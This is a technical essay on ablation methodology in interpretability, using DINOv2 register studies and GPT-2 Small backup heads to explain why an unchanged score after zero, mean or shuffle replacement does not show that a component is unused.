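The study covers the two sizes of DINOv2 in which registers probably matter least. Lappe and Giese examined small, base, large and giant (1.1 billion parameters) models, all with registers. In the two smaller models, [CLS] attends mainly to patches in the last layer. In the two larger models, it attends more to registers, though in the giant model this varies widely between images. For some images it attends mostly to patches, and for others it almost ignores them.

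Lappe and Giese then restricted the last attention layer to either patches or registers by setting attention to the other kind of token to zero. They compared the resulting [CLS] outputs with the intact ones using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors treat the same images as similar. In the small and base models, patches alone gave nearly perfect alignment. In the larger models, the patch-only output diverged from the intact output, and in the giant model registers alone matched the intact output better than patches did. For one photograph, the giant model's patch-only output was almost at right angles to the intact output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

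The replacements were harmless in the small and base DINOv2 models, as these measurements would suggest. If patches alone almost reproduce the [CLS] output in the last layer, image-specific register content can add little. The replacements might do real damage in the giant model, so testing them there would be a good way to check that they can cause damage at all.

But Lappe and Giese removed the registers' whole contribution, including the constant part. They also trained a classifier on the intact [CLS] output, using one image per class, and tested it on the patch-only output. The classifier did poorly in the two larger models. The missing constant could have caused some of this poor performance, as it can with zero-ablation.

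The alignment measure partly avoids this problem because it first subtracts the average output, which removes any contribution that is identical for every image. But a register's contribution is its value multiplied by an attention weight that depends on the [CLS] query, so even a fixed register could contribute more for one image than for another. Mean-substitution would preserve some of that variation because the query would still come from the image, so it might do less damage than the patch-only results suggest.

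### Stated limits and missing tests

Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to frozen features, which come from a network whose weights stay fixed while a probe or matching rule is applied to them. Registers might matter more after fine-tuning, or in few-shot adaptation or image generation. Replacing registers in one layer, or only in late layers, might reveal dependencies that replacing them everywhere misses. They also leave open whether other tokens, such as [CLS] in other vision transformers, would be as replaceable. They note that comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 can't isolate the effect of Gram anchoring, because the models differ in several ways.

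Parodi and colleagues don't report retrieval under any of the three controls, but zeroing the registers lowered retrieval in the small DINOv2 by only 0.6 pp, so there was little loss to explain. The lack of controls on SPair-71k matters more. Zeroing the registers lowered the score there by 9.5 pp in the small DINOv2 and 18.8 pp in DINOv3, and correspondence is the task on which the controls showed a consistent small loss. The synthetic pairs are two copies of one photograph, whereas SPair-71k requires matching a part of one object to the same part of a different object, which could make more use of information about the whole image.

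Parodi and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new probe for each replacement. If they did, unchanged accuracy shows that a linear probe can still learn the classes from the altered features. If they kept the original probe, it shows the stronger result that the altered features still work with a classifier trained on the intact network. Correspondence uses no probe, so this choice doesn't affect it.

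The paper also doesn't describe how the batches were arranged, so the shuffle may have kept some class information. This is unlikely to change the main conclusion, because mean replacement preserved classification equally well, and the mean can't carry information about the host image.

Parodi and colleagues recommend adding either shuffling or mean-substitution to zero-ablation as standard practice. They consider mean-substitution the simplest to implement and shuffling the strongest test of dependence on content, although using a single donor for all layers might make it stronger. Such checks take little compute for models of this size; the entire study took about 12 to 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

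## What an unchanged score does not rule out

When a score survives the replacement of an activation, it is tempting to conclude that the network doesn't use the activation's content. That conclusion requires all of these conditions:

- The replacement removed the content.
- No other part of the network supplies the same information.
- The later layers do not make up for the loss.
- The score depends on whatever the network uses the content for.
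- The test could have detected a loss large enough to matter.

A total ablation at every layer meets the first condition, but the others can still fail.

### When two components carry the same information

Suppose units a and b each output 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, with equal numbers of each animal. The next unit adds the two outputs and answers "dog" if the sum is above 0.75. This is a logical OR, because either unit alone is enough to signal a dog. Replacing the units gives these accuracies:

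| Units replaced | Zero | Mean (0.5) | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a only | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| b only | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under zeros or the mean, each unit looks useless on its own, although the network reads both. Replacing both reveals that the network needs the information from at least one of them. The interaction measures how far the joint gap differs from the sum of the separate ones:

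I = Δ(a and b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b) = −50 − 0 − 0 = −50 pp

Shuffling a alone already lowers accuracy, because a cat input that receives a dog's activation is misclassified. But shuffling can miss redundancy too. If the output follows the majority of three such units, shuffling one of them never changes the answer. Replacing any two of the three with their means also leaves accuracy at 100%, because the third still determines the output.

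A large interaction when two components are zeroed together doesn't prove that they carry the same information, because zeroing also removes both components' mean outputs, and the effects of those losses add up. Joint tests are therefore more informative when the replacements keep the mean.

Researchers can rarely test every combination of components. Four registers form only 15 possible sets, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger sets. In the DINO models, the patches are probably the second source of class information, and replacing all of them would remove the image. Researchers could still replace the registers and [CLS] together and measure segmentation, which uses only the patches.

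### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures redundancy in GPT-2 Small on the two-name task. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. The study measures performance as the correct name's score, or logit, minus the competing name's. Ablating all three name movers lowers this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

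To find such backups, the study ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. A perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in the intact model, so testing one head at a time would not reveal it.

The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. To test whether any similar disruption would expose the same backups, the study also removed other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in the damage they did, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. With these sets removed, the figure fell to 40%.

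Results on other mechanisms were weaker. The growth in a head's effect correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the correlation averaged only 0.12.

### When later layers make up the loss

A network can also preserve its output by changing what later layers contribute. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output for other prompts. They then compared each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's original top answer before and after the replacement.

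After ablation at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from later attention layers contributing more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. The model's training did not use dropout, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

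Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text in several models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was found in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

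A researcher can check for repair by ablating a component while holding a later component at its intact output. If performance falls further than it does from the ablation alone, the later component was compensating for some of the loss. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the eight known backups, the margin fell by another 0.57. Freezing the eight heads at the top of its ranking lowered the margin by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

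Registers have no direct path to the output, so freezing every later component in this check would restore the intact result. The researcher has to freeze only selected parts, such as one MLP layer, and leave the others free to respond.

These language-model results don't show how much repair occurs in DINO. Parodi and colleagues found that mean substitution hardly changed the models' attention, which makes large-scale rerouting of attention unlikely. But attention patterns don't show what the MLPs contribute.

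### How the replacement affects measured repair

Some repair needs no backup at all. Before producing its logits, a language model divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output often makes the stream shorter, so everything that remains gets larger. If S′ is the factor after the ablation and nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

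change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose one head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it gives S/S′ = 1.02. The remaining 9.5 is rescaled to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling alone has hidden 0.19 of the head's contribution.

The replacement affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which the head contributed most. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. For another head, zeroing could raise the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

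Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. They suggest avoiding zero-ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the factor fixed, known backups stood out more clearly, so rescaling had not created the backups.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, explains the remaining repair differently. It argues that the later components already push against the ablated component in the intact network, and that the ablation releases that push rather than causing them to switch on in response to damage.

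The study tests this on true and false statements in four language models. It first finds one or two neurons in each model that account for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. It then changes their activations by a controlled dose λ. A dose of +1 is the intact activation, −1 is the activation from the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. If a backup switched on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. A standing push should instead change in proportion to the dose:

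E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is a later component's contribution to the correct answer, "own" is its contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope γ is its sensitivity to the ablated neurons. A negative γ means the component counteracts those neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well.

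This account helps explain why replacements can produce different amounts of apparent repair. Suppose a neuron outputs 12 for true statements and 8 for false ones, and a later component has γ = −1. The formula gives:

| Replacement | Dose | Change in the later component's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 10 | 0 | +1 |
| Donor with the same answer | +1 | 0 |
| Donor with the opposite answer | −1 | +2 |
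| Zero, for a true statement | −5 | outside the formula's range |
| Zero, for a false statement | +5 | outside the formula's range |

Random donors give an average change of +1, the same as replacement with the mean, but a single donor gives either 0 or +2. Zero is much worse than either replacement because it lies far below both natural values. It resembles an extreme version of the activation for a false statement, so it reverses the signal for true statements and exaggerates it for false ones.

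The study covers only one kind of question and the two-name heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads it could test there followed the formula, all with negative slopes. The formula holds only for doses between −1 and +1. But whether repair happens because a backup switches on or because an existing push relaxes, the output can survive the loss of a component that the network normally uses, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the component is unused.

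### What the score covers

A classification score measures whether the network can still name the object. The network might also use the replaced content to find the object's edges or match its parts, and the score would not detect damage to those abilities. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, ablating neuron circuits harmed their own task far more than other tasks, so a researcher who tested only unrelated tasks would have missed much of the damage.

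An average can also hide losses on a few inputs. If the content matters for only 1% of images and replacing it lowers accuracy on those by 30 percentage points, the overall score falls by 0.3 points. Equal numbers of new mistakes and new corrections leave the score unchanged. It therefore helps to report how many individual answers changed.

Linear probes add another choice. A fixed probe is one that the researcher trains on intact features and then applies to the altered ones, so it measures whether the two are compatible. A retrained probe learns from the altered features and measures what a linear classifier can still decode from them. Suppose the intact feature is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats:

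| Feature after the replacement | Fixed probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs +1, cats −1 | 100% | 100% |
| Dogs 4, cats 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Dogs 0, cats 0 | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, the information survives, but the features have shifted, so the fixed probe's threshold of 0 is now in the wrong place. A researcher who used only a fixed probe could mistake this shift for a loss of information, and one who used only a retrained probe could miss it, even though it might disrupt a later layer trained on the original features.

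Retraining the probe can also hide a real loss when two feature dimensions carry the label and the replacement erases one, because the new probe can learn to rely on the other. High accuracy then shows that the label is still available, but not that both dimensions are intact. Reporting accuracy for both the original and retrained probes separates these cases better than reporting either alone.

As with the DINOv2 registers, a probe may decode information that the network does not need. That information could still matter for another task or after fine-tuning, which can train later layers to use it in new ways.

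### Positive controls

In a positive control, the researcher knows that replacing the content should worsen the score. If the score still doesn't change, the method can't detect that kind of dependence. The control should use the same replacement, at the same layers, on a component that affects the score by the same route. The DINO study's [CLS] control doesn't meet the last requirement.

The researcher also needs independent evidence that the score depends on the component's content. The three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small would be a poor choice, because other heads compensate for most of the effect of removing them.

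A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by planting a dependence of known size. For example, they could randomly split a class of dog images into two new classes, A and B, and add a small signal to a register to mark each image's new class. They would then train a probe on [CLS] to tell A from B, which is possible only if attention carries the signal from the register to [CLS].

Suppose the probe initially classifies all these dogs correctly and they make up 10% of the test images. Replacing the register should then reduce accuracy on them to 50% and the overall score by 5 percentage points. If they make up 2% of the images, the expected drop is 1 point. By reducing the share further, or weakening the signal, the researcher can find the smallest dependence the test detects. A network compiled from code, like the one Miller and colleagues used, allows a similar check because its algorithm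 is known in advance.

A planted signal may be easier to remove than information the network learned to use, because training created no backup copies of it. Removing a planted signal shows whether the replacement and the score work as intended, but it can't rule out redundancy in the information the network learned.

### The size of the change

Researchers should also report how much the replacement changed the network, both at the overwritten activation and at the features that the task reads:

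| Change in the activation | Change in the final features | Likely reason for the unchanged score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The activation varied little between images |
| Large | Small | Later layers ignored the change or corrected it |
| Large | Large | The task did not depend on the altered directions |

Mean-substitution is still valid when it changes a register only slightly. If a register varies by only 1% around its mean, the replacement still removes all of that variation, and the score should drop if the network depends on it. But an unchanged score can't show that the network would perform as well after a large change to the register.

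A few very large entries can dominate a vector's length, so it is more useful to compare the change a replacement makes with the natural difference between two images or classes. The dose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes this comparison for a single neuron.

### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the replacement had no effect. A non-significant result may mean the effect is small, or that the test used too few images to detect a large one.

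An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the effect is small. Before running the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, such as 1 percentage point, below which a change would not matter. The researcher then usually tests separately whether the true change is above −1 point and whether it is below +1 point, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1 points.

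Suppose a replacement lowers accuracy by 0.3 pp in a small study and in a large one:

| | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 32 | 320 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 29 | 290 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 pp | −0.3 pp |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to +1.2 pp | −0.8 to +0.2 pp |
| 90% confidence interval | −1.6 to +1.0 pp | −0.7 to +0.1 pp |

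Neither change is statistically significant, because both 95% intervals include zero. But only the large study establishes equivalence within 1 percentage point, since the true loss in the small study could plausibly be 1.5 points. Neither study is large enough to establish equivalence within 0.5 points.

Parodi and colleagues say their controls stay within about 1 percentage point of the intact scores. Their paired permutation tests randomly swap the intact and ablated results for each image to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. These tests can show that zeroing does damage, but they can't show that a control does none. Claiming that all three controls are equivalent to the intact model across three tasks and four models would require all 36 confidence intervals to lie within the chosen margin.

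The right margin depends on the damage the researcher wants to explain. Zeroing the registers in the small DINOv3 lowers classification accuracy by 36.6 pp, so a loss of 1 pp under a control would be less than 3% of that damage. In the small DINOv2 with registers, zeroing them lowers correspondence by 4.8 pp, so a loss of 1 pp would be about a fifth of the damage.
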